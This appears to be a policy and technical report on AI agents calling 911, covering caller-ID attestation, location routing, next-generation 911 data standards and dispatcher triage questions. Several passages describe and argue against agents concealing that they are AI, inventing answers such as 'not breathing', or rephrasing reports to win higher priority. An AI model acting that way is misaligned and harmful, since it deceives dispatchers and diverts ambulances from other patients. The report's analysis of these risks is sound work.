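If a woman's attacker is her husband and the couple shares a tablet, he could read a call transcript like those from Muse and Grok Bot and learn that the police are coming. An agent that makes emergency calls therefore needs a way to hide the record from other people who use the account.

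### When the call-taker hangs up

Disclosure is hardest to defend when a call-taker hears "AI", takes the call for a prank or a sales pitch, and hangs up while a man is having a stroke. If that happened often, an agent that didn't say it was a machine might save more lives than one that did. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the conversation lost fewer sales, which gives this argument some support.

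An agent can get much of that benefit without hiding anything. It can start with "14 Elm Street, apartment 3, possible medical emergency" and then say that it is an AI. If the call-taker then hangs up, she at least has an address and a reason to check it. The agent can also add "I can answer questions" to distinguish itself from a recording. Both changes are easy to make, and a center could test them before anyone concludes that disclosure leads to deaths.

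Concealment would also be hard to keep up. A call-taker will soon ask "Are you with him now?", and an agent posing as a bystander would have to lie or admit what it is. If it lied, the call-taker might give instructions for chest compressions and believe someone was following them. She might also tell the ambulance crew to expect a person at the door to let them in.

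## Proving identity and location over the telephone network

Before anyone speaks on a 911 call, the telephone network sends the 911 center a number and usually a location. The company that put the call on the network may also have signed a statement about the number. A call-taker can compare this information with what an AI agent says. But engineers designed these signals to identify telephone lines and the people who pay for them, so they are a poor guide to who or what is talking.

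### The number shown and the signature behind it

When someone dials 911 on a mobile phone, the carrier supplies the caller's number from the subscriber's account, but on many internet calls the customer's own equipment supplies it. This is often harmless, as when a company shows its main number instead of the line it is calling from, but it also lets a swatter call under a stranger's number.

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards meant to expose false caller numbers. Congress told the FCC in 2019 to make telephone companies adopt it on their internet-based networks. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from May, explains how it works. The company that puts a call on the network writes a short record containing the caller's number, the company's name and an attestation level of A, B or C. It signs the record with a digital certificate and sends it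 in the message that sets up the call. The company at the other end fetches a public key to check that the signature is genuine. Eleven approved authorities issue the certificates, and companies must renew them periodically, so the system's governing body can shut out a company that signs falsely.

An A means the company put the call on the network itself, knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that link. A C means it can't meet either standard, for example because it is only passing on a call from abroad.

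Even a correct A attestation is evidence only about the customer and the number. It doesn't show that a human is speaking, that the customer knows about the call or that anyone is ill. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. That was wrong because the calls showed a false number, but a correct attestation wouldn't have revealed that the voice was cloned either.

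When an AI agent places a call, it may not be obvious who the customer is. If the agent's maker buys calling in bulk and passes it on to users, the telephone company may know only the maker, and an A-level attestation would provide no information about the user. If the agent shows the user's own mobile number but the call enters the network through a company that didn't issue that number, the call would normally get a B. That company might have made the user prove control of the number, perhaps with a texted code, but the industry disagrees about which proofs justify an A.

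Wrong attestations are common. The FCC cites an industry figure that 48% of illegal calls carry an A attestation. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health care providers, and more than half had an A or a B. One company's data for early 2025 showed that some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so for 57%. These figures mostly describe fraud and nuisance calls to consumers, so they don't give the error rate for calls to 911.

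A missing signature is weak evidence too, because older equipment along the route can't carry it. The share of US calls that arrived with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. A 911 center that distrusted every call with a C would also be unfair to many deaf callers. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for deaf people's calls, told the FCC that its telephone company intends to give those calls a C.

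Many call-takers cannot see the attestation. Older 911 centers receive calls over dedicated voice lines that carry a number but no signature. Newer centers on internet-based networks could receive the attestation, but call-takers would see it only if their software displays it.

### The FCC's 2026 proposals on telephone companies

The FCC made three related proposals this year. The April proposal, which the commissioners adopted 3-0, covers what a telephone company must find out about its own customers, according to Wiley's *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* (2026).

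The May proposal would require a telephone company, before accepting another company's calls, to collect that company's legal name, a real business address, the names of anyone who owns 10% or more of it, and details of any investigations in the past five years. The accepting company would then have to check this information, monitor the traffic and cut off any likely source of illegal calls. The current rule is aimed at companies that carry a high volume of illegal traffic, and the FCC would remove that threshold. The FCC also proposes base fines of $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to make these checks, and $1,000 per call for improper attestations and unsigned calls.

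For AI agents, the most useful change is probably that the company dealing directly with the user would choose the attestation level, even if it only resells another company's service. That company is more likely to know who the user is. But the FCC acknowledges that the network operator might have to sign a call with an A-level attestation without knowing whether the user has any right to the number.

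The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (July 2026) concerns a public database with more than 11,000 filings in which telephone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. A company may accept calls directly from another only if the other is listed. The FCC wants stricter filing requirements and better ways to keep bad companies out. It also worries that some firms provide voice service without realizing that the rules apply to them. It interprets the term voice service broadly, whatever technology or trade name a firm uses, so a startup that sells calling services to AI agents may well have to file.

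These proposals would do little to stop a false 911 call in progress. The May proposal would make companies block unsigned internet calls, except those to 911, 988 and "other public safety calls". It is unclear whether that phrase covers calls to a poison center or a sheriff's ten-digit line. If it doesn't, a telephone company might have to block an agent's unsigned call about a real poisoning. The FCC asks whether its existing blocking rules, which name only 911, should also protect calls to 988 and other emergency services, and whether this would expose 988 to more false and malicious calls.

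The FCC also asks whether telephone companies should report suspicious 911 calls, and whether 911 authorities should be able to report false numbers. After a swatting call, these reports and better customer records could help investigators find the person behind it. But even if the FCC adopted the May proposals before the end of 2026, they would take effect in late 2027 at the earliest.

### Location on landline, mobile and internet calls

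The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), its June order on 911 networks, describes how the older system uses a landline's address on file. A special switch compares the caller's location with the areas that local centers serve and sends the call to the right center, which then looks up the number in a database to get the address. The address is good evidence of where the line ends, but a caller using a cordless handset may be elsewhere on the property.

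Under a 2024 FCC rule, mobile carriers route a 911 call by the phone's position if they can quickly locate the phone to within 165 meters with 90% confidence. Otherwise, they route it by the cell tower. A better estimate often follows during the call. For 80% of mobile 911 calls, federal rules require carriers to provide either a location accurate to within 50 meters or a dispatchable location. Apple and Google phones can also send their own location estimate to many 911 centers when the user dials 911. These methods all locate the phone, and the patient may be somewhere else.

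An internet telephone service generally relies on the address the customer registered, unless it can find the location automatically. In 2008 a family in Calgary called 911 over an internet line for their 18-month-old son, Elijah Luck. The ambulance went to their former home near Toronto, more than 2,500 kilometers away, and the boy died. American providers must give customers a way to update their address, but people forget to.

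It isn't settled how these duties apply to a cloud agent. The FCC's 911 rules cover internet services that can only make outgoing calls, but define them as needing a broadband connection at the user's location. An agent's maker could argue that its service falls outside the rules because the agent connects from a data center rather than from the home of the person who needs an ambulance. A regulator could answer that the user's tablet or phone also needs a connection.

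### The callback number

The callback number is useful partly because the center can test it by calling back if the line drops. If the person who answers knows about the emergency, the number was probably genuine. If they know nothing about it, the report deserves more suspicion, although a mistyped or shared number could also be the cause. Some 911 calls come from mobile phones with no working callback number, because American carriers must connect 911 calls even from phones without a subscription.

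A number rented for an agent may accept incoming calls, but when a 911 call-taker calls back, the software that answers has to recognize the call as part of the same emergency. Otherwise the agent might treat it as a new conversation and ask the call-taker how it can help. The user's own phone is usually a better callback number, unless the user is hiding. If the user can't answer, the agent could answer that phone or pass the call to a relative.

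### A call from Virginia about a ranch in Nebraska

Suppose Ruth Hale lives on a ranch in Cherry County, Nebraska, which is larger than Connecticut and has fewer than 6,000 people. She falls in her kitchen, can't get up and tells the agent on her tablet to call 911. The agent's software runs in a data center in Virginia, and its maker has an office in San Francisco. Her account still lists the Omaha apartment she left last year, and her mobile phone is charging on the counter.

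Where the call goes depends on how the agent places it and what address the maker has registered:

| How the agent calls | Who would answer | Location on the screen | Where a callback goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 over the internet, with the maker's office registered | San Francisco | The maker's office | The agent's number |
| 911 over the internet, with her old address registered | Omaha | The apartment | The agent's number |
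| 911 over the internet, with the ranch registered | Cherry County | The ranch | The agent's number |
| 911 over the internet, with no address registered | A national relay operator, if the provider connects the call | None | The agent's number |
| The Cherry County sheriff's ten-digit number | Cherry County | Normally none | The number the agent shows |
| 911 through her own mobile phone | Very probably Cherry County | The phone's estimated position | Her phone |

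None of these calls goes to Virginia, because the server's location doesn't affect the route unless someone has registered the data center's address.

The old apartment is the most dangerous entry in the table because the error is harder to notice. A call-taker in San Francisco who sees an office building and hears about a ranch will realize that something is wrong, but one in Omaha sees an ordinary home address in the right state. If the agent reads out the same address from the account, the two wrong addresses will match, and a crew may start driving to the apartment. Ruth can still talk, so the agent should ask her where she is before it calls.

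Registering the ranch's address solves the problem until she travels. Calling the ten-digit number also reaches the right county if the agent looked up the right number, but the call may wait behind 911 calls, and the agent has to say the address aloud.

Calling through her handset is better in most respects, because her carrier supplies the number, the phone supplies its current position, and a callback reaches her. An internet call that merely displays her mobile number still enters the network somewhere else and doesn't carry the phone's position, so a product's claim to call "from your own number" is no evidence that a 911 center could find the user.

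An agent also can't always place a call from the handset by itself. Android lets an ordinary app open the dialer with 911 filled in, but the user has to press the call button, which Ruth can't reach. Google could build automatic 911 calling into the phone, as it did with its automated emergency message. If the ranch has no mobile signal, the phone may place the call over Wi-Fi, and the center may again have to rely on a registered address. The tablet's internet call might then be her only way to reach anyone.

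If the call does reach San Francisco, the call-taker has to find a number for Cherry County's center and transfer the call. Older systems generally can't send the caller's data to a center in another state, so she may have to read it out to a colleague in Nebraska while Ruth waits.

### Next-generation 911

Next-generation 911 could make that transfer much easier. Its main technical standard is i3, from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). Under i3, the message that sets up a call can carry the caller's location, a callback number and links to further information. The telephone company keeps its customers' locations on a server. A routing service in the 911 network uses a mapping database to find which center covers the caller's location, then applies local rules, such as where to send calls when a center is overloaded. A separate service checks street addresses against a digital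 map.

The originating telephone companies, or carriers working for them, deliver calls to agreed entry points, where a firewall protects the network. An agent's maker would ordinarily send its calls through one of these companies. If that company had Ruth's current address, her call could reach Nebraska with the right location from anywhere in the country. If it had only the Omaha apartment, the new network would still deliver the wrong address, because checking that an address exists doesn't show that she lives there.

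The change is well under way but far from complete. According to the FCC, 911 authorities have made more than 190 requests since March 2025 for telephone companies to begin the first phase. The requests cover more than 2,200 centers across at least part of 28 states. Only one authority had requested the second phase by June 2026. A request starts a timetable, so some of these centers may not have the service yet. Many places will run old and new equipment side by side for years, with gateways translating between them.

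The June order is a final rule about keeping these networks running. Next-generation systems gather calls from large areas and carry them long distances, so one fault can cut off 911 in several states. Some recent outages began with a single severed fiber cable. The FCC extended its reliability rules to more companies, including those that provide real-time location services and essential gateways. It also replaced their annual certification with an initial filing that they must update when something important changes.

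Interoperability, the ability of different 911 networks to exchange calls and their data, is the part of the order that matters for a misrouted agent call. The order requires network operators to report what they have done to achieve this across state lines. The FCC is still seeking comment on more detailed requirements, so a San Francisco center can't count on being able to send Ruth's data to Nebraska.

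### Information attached to a call

A next-generation call can also carry a description of the caller's equipment and the companies involved. Gellens, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Additional Data Related to an Emergency Call*, set out the format, which is an internet standard with the number RFC 7852. It has five blocks:

- the name, type and contact details of whoever supplied the data
- the kind of telephone service, and whether the caller is likely to move
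- the device, with its manufacturer, model and identifying number
- the owner or subscriber
- a free-text comment

The device and every company that handles the call may add blocks of information, but anyone who adds one must also identify themselves. A company is expected to give contact details for a support desk that 911 centers can reach at any hour. That contact is separate from the callback number, which is useful when an AI agent places the call because a call-taker could ring Ruth about her hip and the agent's maker about a software fault.

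Gellens and colleagues wanted the device type to help a call-taker tell whether a person started the call or the device followed programmed instructions. Their 2016 list of device types includes alarms, sensors, vehicles, smartphone apps and game consoles, but no AI agents. The "relay" service type doesn't fit because it requires a human helper. For now, an agent's maker could label the company "other" and write in the comment block, "AI agent calling; user asked for this call." If the call-taker's software showed the comment, she would know what was calling before the agent spoke.

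NENA's i3 design uses this format, and Europe's internet-based version of eCall builds on it. A center that still relies on older voice lines can't receive the data directly.

### Emergency messages without a conversation

Some devices have no further information to send after their first report. The standard *Non-interactive Emergency Calls* (RFC 8876; Rosen, Schulzrinne and colleagues, 2020) describes how they can send a data message without a voice call. The network routes the message by location, like any other emergency call.

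The message contains a unique identifier, the sender, the time, an incident number, and the type of event with its urgency, severity and certainty. The location is sent alongside the message. In the paper's example, a sensor reports a burglary with "expected" urgency, "moderate" severity and "likely" certainty. If the message is garbled, the center's system can return an error code, but it can still accept a faulty message that contains useful information.

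The certainty field would suit AI agents. The underlying alert format has five settings: observed, likely, possible, unlikely and unknown. "Likely" means a better than even chance. In the earlier base-rate example, that label would be inaccurate for the detector's raw flags but accurate for the cases left after both the question and the human review. An agent's maker could work out the right setting from its own records, which is safer than letting the model judge its own confidence.

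The standard lets a device contact a 911 center that has no record of it. It also lets a sensor report to an intermediary, such as a security company, which decides whether to alert the center. Rosen and colleagues give good reasons for using an intermediary. A sensor may be faulty, the protocol has no built-in limit on the number of messages, and a human call-taker typically has to handle each one. They say it must be possible to refuse alerts from unknown senders, and they warn that some places may prohibit automated emergency calls or penalize false ones.

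The standard doesn't define a way to call the sender back, because most sensors can't take a call. An AI agent can take calls, and it would lose this main advantage over a sensor if it sent only a silent message. The format makes more sense for the proposed data channel for AI alerts, where the center could read a report first and then call the user. American centers appear to have used the format little so far, and those on older voice networks can't receive it.

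### The alarm industry's private link

Alarm companies already send data to 911 centers through a more closed system called ASAP-to-PSAP (Automated Secure Alarm Protocol). It is a joint project of the alarm industry's trade association and APCO, a professional body for emergency communications staff. When a burglar alarm goes off, the monitoring company's computer sends the details through an industry hub and a police data network into the center's dispatch software, so no operator has to phone the center's ten-digit line.

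The message includes the type of alarm, the address, the sensor that went off, and contact details for the monitoring company and the property. The center's software accepts or rejects the message, and the two sides can then exchange updates, such as news that the owner has arrived with a key. Companies can also check customers' addresses against the center's records in advance. This check would have caught an invalid ranch address before Ruth fell.

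Only monitoring companies that have joined the system can send these messages, so a homeowner or a stranger's software can't. By the early 2020s, more than a hundred of the country's several thousand centers had joined. The membership requirement gives a center good evidence of who sent a message but doesn't prevent false alarms, which are common.

The alarm system is probably the better model for AI agents that report emergencies as data. A center would know which companies were sending reports and could suspend one that sent too many bad ones. But the alarm system uses a short list of event types, while an AI agent writes its own account of what happened. Software can check that an address exists much more easily than it can check a statement like "she seems confused". Small companies that make agents might also struggle to join, and their users would still need an ordinary call to 911.

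### Drafts that mention AI

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFC standards, has a working group on the STIR half of STIR/SHAKEN. Its charter, reproduced in *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (stir) Internet Drafts*, lists swatting among the problems that false numbers cause, but the group mainly works on ways to verify that a caller has the right to use a number. Its six drafts as of June 2026 cover subjects such as checking and logging certificates, and none of their summaries mentions a label for AI callers.

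Individuals can also post drafts through the IETF without its endorsement. Three recent ones deal with AI on internet calls, though for other purposes. One, *AI-Session-ID Problem Statement* (2026), argues for an identifier that stays with an AI session as a call moves between systems. Such an identifier might help investigators match a 911 call to an agent's logs. Another, *AI Pref RT Bindings* (2026), would let the parties to a call state and negotiate their preferences about AI processing of the call's data.

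*SIP Extension for Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (McCarthy-Howe, 2025) proposes letting equipment on a call signal that it supports MCP, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. This would be a poor substitute for disclosing that the caller is an AI, since a human's phone system could support MCP too. The draft expired in April 2026.

Labeling a call as coming from an AI agent may not need a new protocol. The STIR group has finished a standard, RFC 9795, that lets a signed call carry a name and a reason for calling, so an agent's maker could have its telephone company sign "Acme AI agent". The IETF could also add "AI agent" to the device types in RFC 7852. Either label would help a call-taker choose her first question. But a swatter would leave the label off, so a call without one could still come from a machine.

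## Answering a dispatcher's questions

The call-taker has to find out what is wrong with the patient. Many centers do this with the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a triage protocol that the American physician Jeff Clawson invented and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED) maintain. Its most important questions assume that the caller can look at the patient, so an AI agent will often be unable to answer them well.

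### From six questions to a code

Every MPDS call opens with the same six questions. Training slides from Warren County, Ohio, list them in order: address, phone number, what happened, the patient's age, whether the patient is awake and whether the patient is breathing.

The call-taker uses the answer about what happened to choose a numbered protocol, such as the one for falls or chest pain, and then asks the questions in it. Most protocols include "Is s/he completely alert?" According to Fraizer's *Completely Alert*, if the caller answers vaguely, for instance that the patient is "kind of lethargic", the call-taker may then ask whether the patient is responding appropriately. The call-taker treats anything short of a yes as a no, so the system errs toward sending too much help rather than too little.

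The answers produce a code such as 21-D-2, which means a bleeding patient (protocol 21) who is not alert. The letter gives the level of urgency. Clawson and Dernocoeur's *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch* lists six levels: Omega (the lowest), Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo (the highest). The codes are the same everywhere, but each ambulance system decides what to send for each one.

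A dispatcher needs the fewest answers for a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* examined an English ambulance service that gave the arrest code and the highest level of response to patients who were neither conscious nor breathing. The Northern Ireland Ambulance Service's *CFR Codeset* (2022) has two Echo codes for a suspected arrest, 9-E-1 if the patient is not breathing and 9-E-2 if the breathing is uncertain.

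The call-taker then reads out instructions while help is on the way. IAED Journal, the academies' magazine, describes a call-taker coaching a woman who had two children asleep in the next room and nobody to help her. The call-taker told her where to put her hands and how deep and fast to press, and counted the rhythm.

### Four kinds of caller

Call-takers sort callers by how close they are to the patient. In *Calling Party Differentiation*, a guide from Montgomery County, Maryland, a first-party caller is the patient. A second-party caller is with the patient or knows the patient and their condition intimately. A third-party caller, such as a driver who passes someone lying by the road, fits neither description. A fourth-party caller is a professional organization that passes on a request for help, such as the police or a company that monitors medical alarms.

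An AI agent doesn't fit any of these well. Like a second party, it may have detailed information about a user's medicines and past illnesses, even more than his wife has, but it has no better view of him than the passing driver. It relays a report as an alarm company does, but without a trained operator. Calling it a fourth party could mislead people, because some researchers use that term for police officers and other responders at the scene.

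The classification affects how the call-taker treats the words "I don't know". In another article, Fraizer describes a 16-year-old boy who collapsed during a volleyball game and was gasping every five seconds. The call-taker didn't recognize the gasps as a sign of dying and opened the protocol for a sick person. Several minutes passed before she asked about a defibrillator. Someone fetched one, but nobody used it, and the boy did not recover. Under a later MPDS rule, if a second-party caller is unsure whether an unconscious patient is breathing, the call-taker assumes that he isn't until someone shows otherwise. The rule is meant for callers who can observe the patient. Normal breathing is usually easy to see, so if a wife has looked at her husband and isn't sure, her doubt is some evidence that he isn't breathing normally, while an agent is unsure only because it can't see him.

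MPDS has a protocol for remote callers, protocol 32, "Unknown Problem (Person Down)". Fraizer notes that under it the dispatcher asks whether the person appears to be awake, a simpler question than whether he is completely alert. This protocol probably fits an agent making an unprompted call, since the agent is a third party, though one with unusually good information about the patient.

In a delegated call, the patient may be able to answer the dispatcher's questions herself. Ruth Hale, the rancher who fell in her kitchen, can do this if her agent puts her on the line. The call-takers interviewed for *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* thought that information directly from the patient gave them a better basis for deciding what to send.

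### What studies of callers found

Most of the research on caller type concerns cardiac arrest, partly because ambulance crews can confirm afterwards whether the call-taker was right. In *The Accuracy of Predicting Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Services Dispatchers*, Gratton, Carlson and colleagues (2003) studied 506 patients whom a call-taker or an ambulance crew had classed as in arrest. Call-takers identified 68% of the real arrests, and 65% of the arrests they reported were real. The 65% figure varied significantly with the type of caller. ILCOR, an international resuscitation committee, summarizes this pattern in its *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024) as lower accuracy with third-party callers than with patients, people beside them or responders at the scene.

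Alfsen, Møller and colleagues (2015), in *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, analyzed recordings of 21 calls from Copenhagen, 8 in which the call-taker recognized the arrest and 13 in which she didn't. In seven of the eight recognized arrests the caller could see the patient, and in the eighth the caller could talk to someone who was with him. Two callers were not at the scene, and the call-taker missed the arrest both times. One was calling for a woman in another part of the country whose husband had collapsed. Once the call-takers learned that these callers were elsewhere, they stopped asking the questions used to identify an arrest and sent help based on the description. Both patients got a basic ambulance, while the patients in all eight recognized arrests got a unit with a physician.

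The researchers chose these calls to find themes, so the counts can't be used to estimate rates. The caller could see the patient in nine of the 13 missed arrests, so being there did not guarantee that an arrest would be recognized.

A much larger study suggests how often distance limits the help a dispatcher can give. In *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation for traumatic patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Lu, Fang and Lin (2019) reviewed emergency calls in Tainan, Taiwan, to find what had stopped call-takers from giving full instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which consists mainly of chest compressions. Among 3,926 arrests with medical causes, the caller was not beside the patient in 27.6%. This includes callers who were nearby but couldn't easily reach the patient. In 10%, the caller was physically distant, which is closer to an agent's position.

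A dispatch center can also send more help than needed because the caller is not near the patient. In *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, 38% of the calls given too high a priority were in the category "undefined problem". Call-takers used this category when the caller was not near the patient, was too agitated to answer, or had not been asked enough questions, so distance explains only part of the 38%.

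*Effect and accuracy of emergency dispatch telephone guidance to bystanders in trauma* covered 311 calls about injuries. Call-takers identified only 35% of the first aid that patients needed, but their misses were not associated with the type of caller. The study grouped callers as relatives, police officers, health workers and other types, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the caller's distance from the patient.

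Medical expertise can also keep a caller from getting instructions. ILCOR cites a Finnish study in which call-takers gave CPR instructions to 40% of relatives and 27% of other lay callers, but to only 2% of health professionals, because they assumed the professionals already knew what to do. A dispatcher could make the same assumption about an agent that uses terms like "bradycardia" and "syncope", even though it can't see or touch the patient, so the agent should use ordinary words.

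All these callers were human, but the finding about distance probably applies to AI agents too, because it results from not being able to see the patient, and an agent can't see him either. The size of the effect may differ, because a distant relative can describe how the patient's wife sounded on the phone, while an agent can search his records and call three neighbors at once.

### A watch that finds no pulse

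Suppose that Paul Vance, aged 61, wears a watch that measures his pulse and reports to his AI agent. At 10:41 one evening the watch stops detecting a pulse. It taps his wrist and sounds an alarm, as Apple's watch does before trying to call emergency services when it detects a hard fall and then no movement for about a minute. Vance doesn't react, and he doesn't answer a message or a phone call from the agent. At 10:43 the agent calls 911 and says that it is an AI.

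| Question | What the agent knows | What it only infers | What it should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's the address? | His account lists 22 Mill Lane, apartment 5, and the watch is in that building | He is in his own apartment | "22 Mill Lane, apartment 5, from his account. His watch is in the building." |
| What number are you calling from? | Its own callback number and his mobile number | He won't pick up | Its own number, then his if asked |
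| What happened? | The watch lost his pulse at 10:41, and he hasn't responded to anything since | Cardiac arrest, or a loose watch | "His watch can't detect a pulse, and he isn't responding to me." |
| How old is he? | The date of birth in his account | The date is correct | "Sixty-one, from his account." |
| Is he awake? | He hasn't responded for two minutes | He is unconscious | "I don't know. He hasn't answered for two minutes." |
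| Is he breathing? | Nothing | If the reading is right, probably not | "I don't know. I can't see or hear him." |
| Is anyone with him? | A neighbor has a key | He is alone | "I don't know. I can call a neighbor who has a key." |
| Is there a defibrillator? | Nothing | Nothing | "I don't know." |

The most important wording is in the third row. If the agent says "His watch can't detect a pulse" instead of "He has no pulse", the call-taker can ask whether the watch might have come off. The watch's sensor shines light into the skin and measures what comes back, so a loose strap can produce a reading much like that of a stopped heart.

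It isn't obvious which code these answers should produce. Protocol 32 has a Bravo code for medical alarms with no information about the patient, and a Delta code for when it is doubtful that the person is alive. A call-taker who gives more weight to the missing pulse might open the cardiac arrest protocol instead. Any of these choices could be reasonable, but the call-taker needs to know how little the agent has seen to choose well.

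### What an invented answer does

Language models tend to answer when a question calls for it, as with the false promises of help described earlier. A dispatcher's question such as "Is he breathing?" seems to call for a yes or no.

If the agent answers "yes", the call-taker will treat Vance as unconscious but breathing, which usually leads to the protocol for fainting and unconsciousness. In Copenhagen, call-takers abandoned the cardiac arrest questions when callers said that the patient was breathing. The mistake is also hard to correct. IAED Journal advises call-takers to enter a second-party caller's answer even if background noises suggest otherwise. If the neighbor then arrives with her key, the call-taker may no longer be considering chest compressions.

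If the agent answers "no", the code becomes 9-E-1 and a crew may leave another patient for a watch left on a bathroom shelf. But the same answer can bring faster help if the arrest is real. Greenville County, South Carolina, responds at Delta level to a suspected arrest, even if the caller is unsure whether the patient is breathing. Several of its codes for "unknown status" get Bravo, and a carbon monoxide alarm gets Alpha if nobody at the scene can be reached. An agent that claimed to know that Vance wasn't breathing might therefore raise the response to him two levels, from Bravo to Delta.

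Saying "not breathing" when the agent doesn't know would be a bad policy even for users' own good. Call-takers would soon learn that agents do this, and would discount the answer when it was true. The lie is also often unnecessary, because uncertainty doesn't always lower the response. In San Bernardino County, California, ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025) sets the same minimum response for a burn patient of unknown status as for an unconscious one. *Unknown Status/Other Codes Not Applicable* (Clawson, Patterson and Weight, 2018) explains that on the electrocution protocol, a patient who is awake and alert but whose breathing is unknown can get a Delta code by default. An agent can't tell which rule the center is using, and it shouldn't choose its answers by guessing.

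A microphone might help an agent answer the dispatcher's question about breathing. ILCOR describes an experimental system that used an Amazon Echo and an iPhone to detect agonal breathing, the irregular gasps of a dying person. It detected about 97% of the gasps, but it also produced 515 false detections in 164 hours of ordinary sleep sounds, or about three an hour. It would therefore need to wait for a repeated pattern before alerting anyone. The researchers had not tried it on real cardiac arrests.

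An agent may hear a gasp and mistakenly report that the patient is breathing. Gasping occurs in 30% to 60% of cardiac arrests, and both callers and call-takers often mistake it for normal breathing. The agent should describe the sound ("I hear a gasp about every five seconds") and, if it can, play it to the call-taker.

### Conduct during the call

The agent should stay on the line until the call-taker ends the call. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office's *Phone Dispatcher Procedure Manual* (2021) tells call-takers to keep callers on the line, where it is safe and practical, to get updates on an incident in progress. Under the manual, if a 911 caller on a mobile phone hangs up, the call-taker calls back only if she heard distress, and otherwise makes a record. She may not hear distress in an even, synthetic voice that cuts out after "This is an AI calling about", so if the call drops, the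 agent should immediately call again.

Vance's agent should answer only from evidence, and have that evidence ready. The manual's questions for alarm companies are a useful guide, because those companies also report things they can't see. Call-takers ask for the resident's name and phone number, what the alarm covers, whether the company called the resident and what happened, and whether it has notified someone who can go there. The agent should be able to answer each of these questions in a few words.

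The agent should follow the call-taker's instructions and say at once when it can't. She may tell it to call the neighbor, unlock a smart lock or stop calling Vance's phone so she can call it herself. If she starts giving instructions for chest compressions, replying "okay" would dangerously suggest that someone is there to do them. The agent should say that, as far as it knows, nobody is with Vance.

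The agent can then help most by finding a person who can reach him. If the neighbor answers and agrees to go in, the agent should add her to the call, tell the call-taker who she is, and stop talking. Once she is beside him, she is a second-party caller, so her doubt about whether he's breathing can start treatment, although the agent's could not. According to Barrus, any doubt about breathing should lead to instructions for compressions.

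The agent of the woman who wrote that she was going to kill herself should also try to get her to speak for herself. IAED Journal describes protocol 41, a script for suicidal callers that works only when the call-taker is talking to the person in danger. A call-taker talking to her agent would have to use a more general mental health protocol.

An agent should never argue with the priority it gets. The call-taker can see how many ambulances are free and who else is waiting, and her agency has already decided what response each code gets. Arguing also takes up her time. An agent that had learned the MPDS codes could keep rephrasing its report until it got a higher priority, and thousands of copies of it could do the same for their users.

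The agent must, however, correct any fact that is wrong or out of date. If the call-taker reads back "unconscious, breathing", the agent must say that it doesn't know whether Vance is breathing. If the watch picks up his pulse again, the agent must report that immediately, even though the ambulance may then slow down or turn around. The agent should leave the decision to cancel to the call-taker, because a returning pulse doesn't explain why Vance isn't answering.

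### Compared with a panicked bystander

People in an emergency often shout, forget their address or hang up. An agent doesn't panic, has the address on file and can repeat it as often as the call-taker needs, so it might give a better report than a terrified relative.

Some evidence suggests that distress slows callers. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, analyzed 200 Scottish ambulance calls that used MPDS. Emotion was a potential barrier in 45.5% of them. Upset callers took a median of 65 seconds to lay the patient flat, against 34 seconds for the rest. Angry callers took 100 seconds to start compressions after the instruction, against 50 for the rest. The chance of survival falls by an estimated 10% for every minute without CPR.

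But these are delays in moving the patient and pressing on the chest, which a calm agent can't do at all. The researchers also excluded callers who were not with the patient, so the study doesn't compare distressed bystanders with calm callers at a distance. The Tainan study comes closer to that comparison. An overly distraught caller was an obstacle in 3.2% of medical arrests, and the caller not being beside the patient was an obstacle in almost nine times as many.

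Most upset callers can still cooperate. ILCOR cites a study that rated only 8.4% of callers as uncooperative or hysterical, and those callers started compressions quickly once the call-taker had reassured them. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*, stressed callers took a median of 164 seconds to begin compressions and calm callers took 146, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three quarters of each group began compressions. Patients are more likely to be in cardiac arrest when the caller expresses emotion, and a call-taker loses that clue when an even-toned synthetic voice makes the report.

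Large tests on emergency calls have used AI to listen to incoming calls. In a Danish trial that ILCOR summarizes, software listened to 169,049 calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and a randomly chosen half of its alerts were shown to call-takers. The software alone detected 85% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for call-takers without alerts, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of call-takers' own judgments. Call-takers who received the alerts recognized 93.1% of arrests, not a significant improvement over the 90.5% recognized by those who didn't.

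This shows that a speech model can recognize a cardiac arrest from what a person at the scene says, but it is weak evidence that a model can make a good report when nobody is there. In 28% of the arrests that the software missed, the caller had said that the patient was breathing normally, which would have misled a human listener too. A maker could test its agent's reporting directly by staging calls in which the agent has no information about breathing and counting how often it still answers yes or no.

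Vance is alone, so the alternative to the agent's call is probably no call, and the comparison with a bystander hardly matters. Where there is a bystander, the two can share the work. The agent can give the address and the list of medicines while the wife continues chest compressions on her husband. It could help even more if she speaks little English, since callers with a language barrier take longer to give an address and to start CPR. But the agent would have to translate everything she says. If she says "he's breathing, but gasping" and the agent passes on only "he's breathing", the call-taker may not realize that his heart has stopped.

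## Call volume and the cost of each extra call

While a call-taker questions Paul Vance's agent about his pulse, she can't answer other calls. That is a good use of her time if his heart has stopped. But if the agent called because his watch was lying on a bathroom shelf, the call is needless, meaning that nobody needed help and the center learned nothing useful. The tenth report of a real crash is usually needless too if an ambulance is already there.

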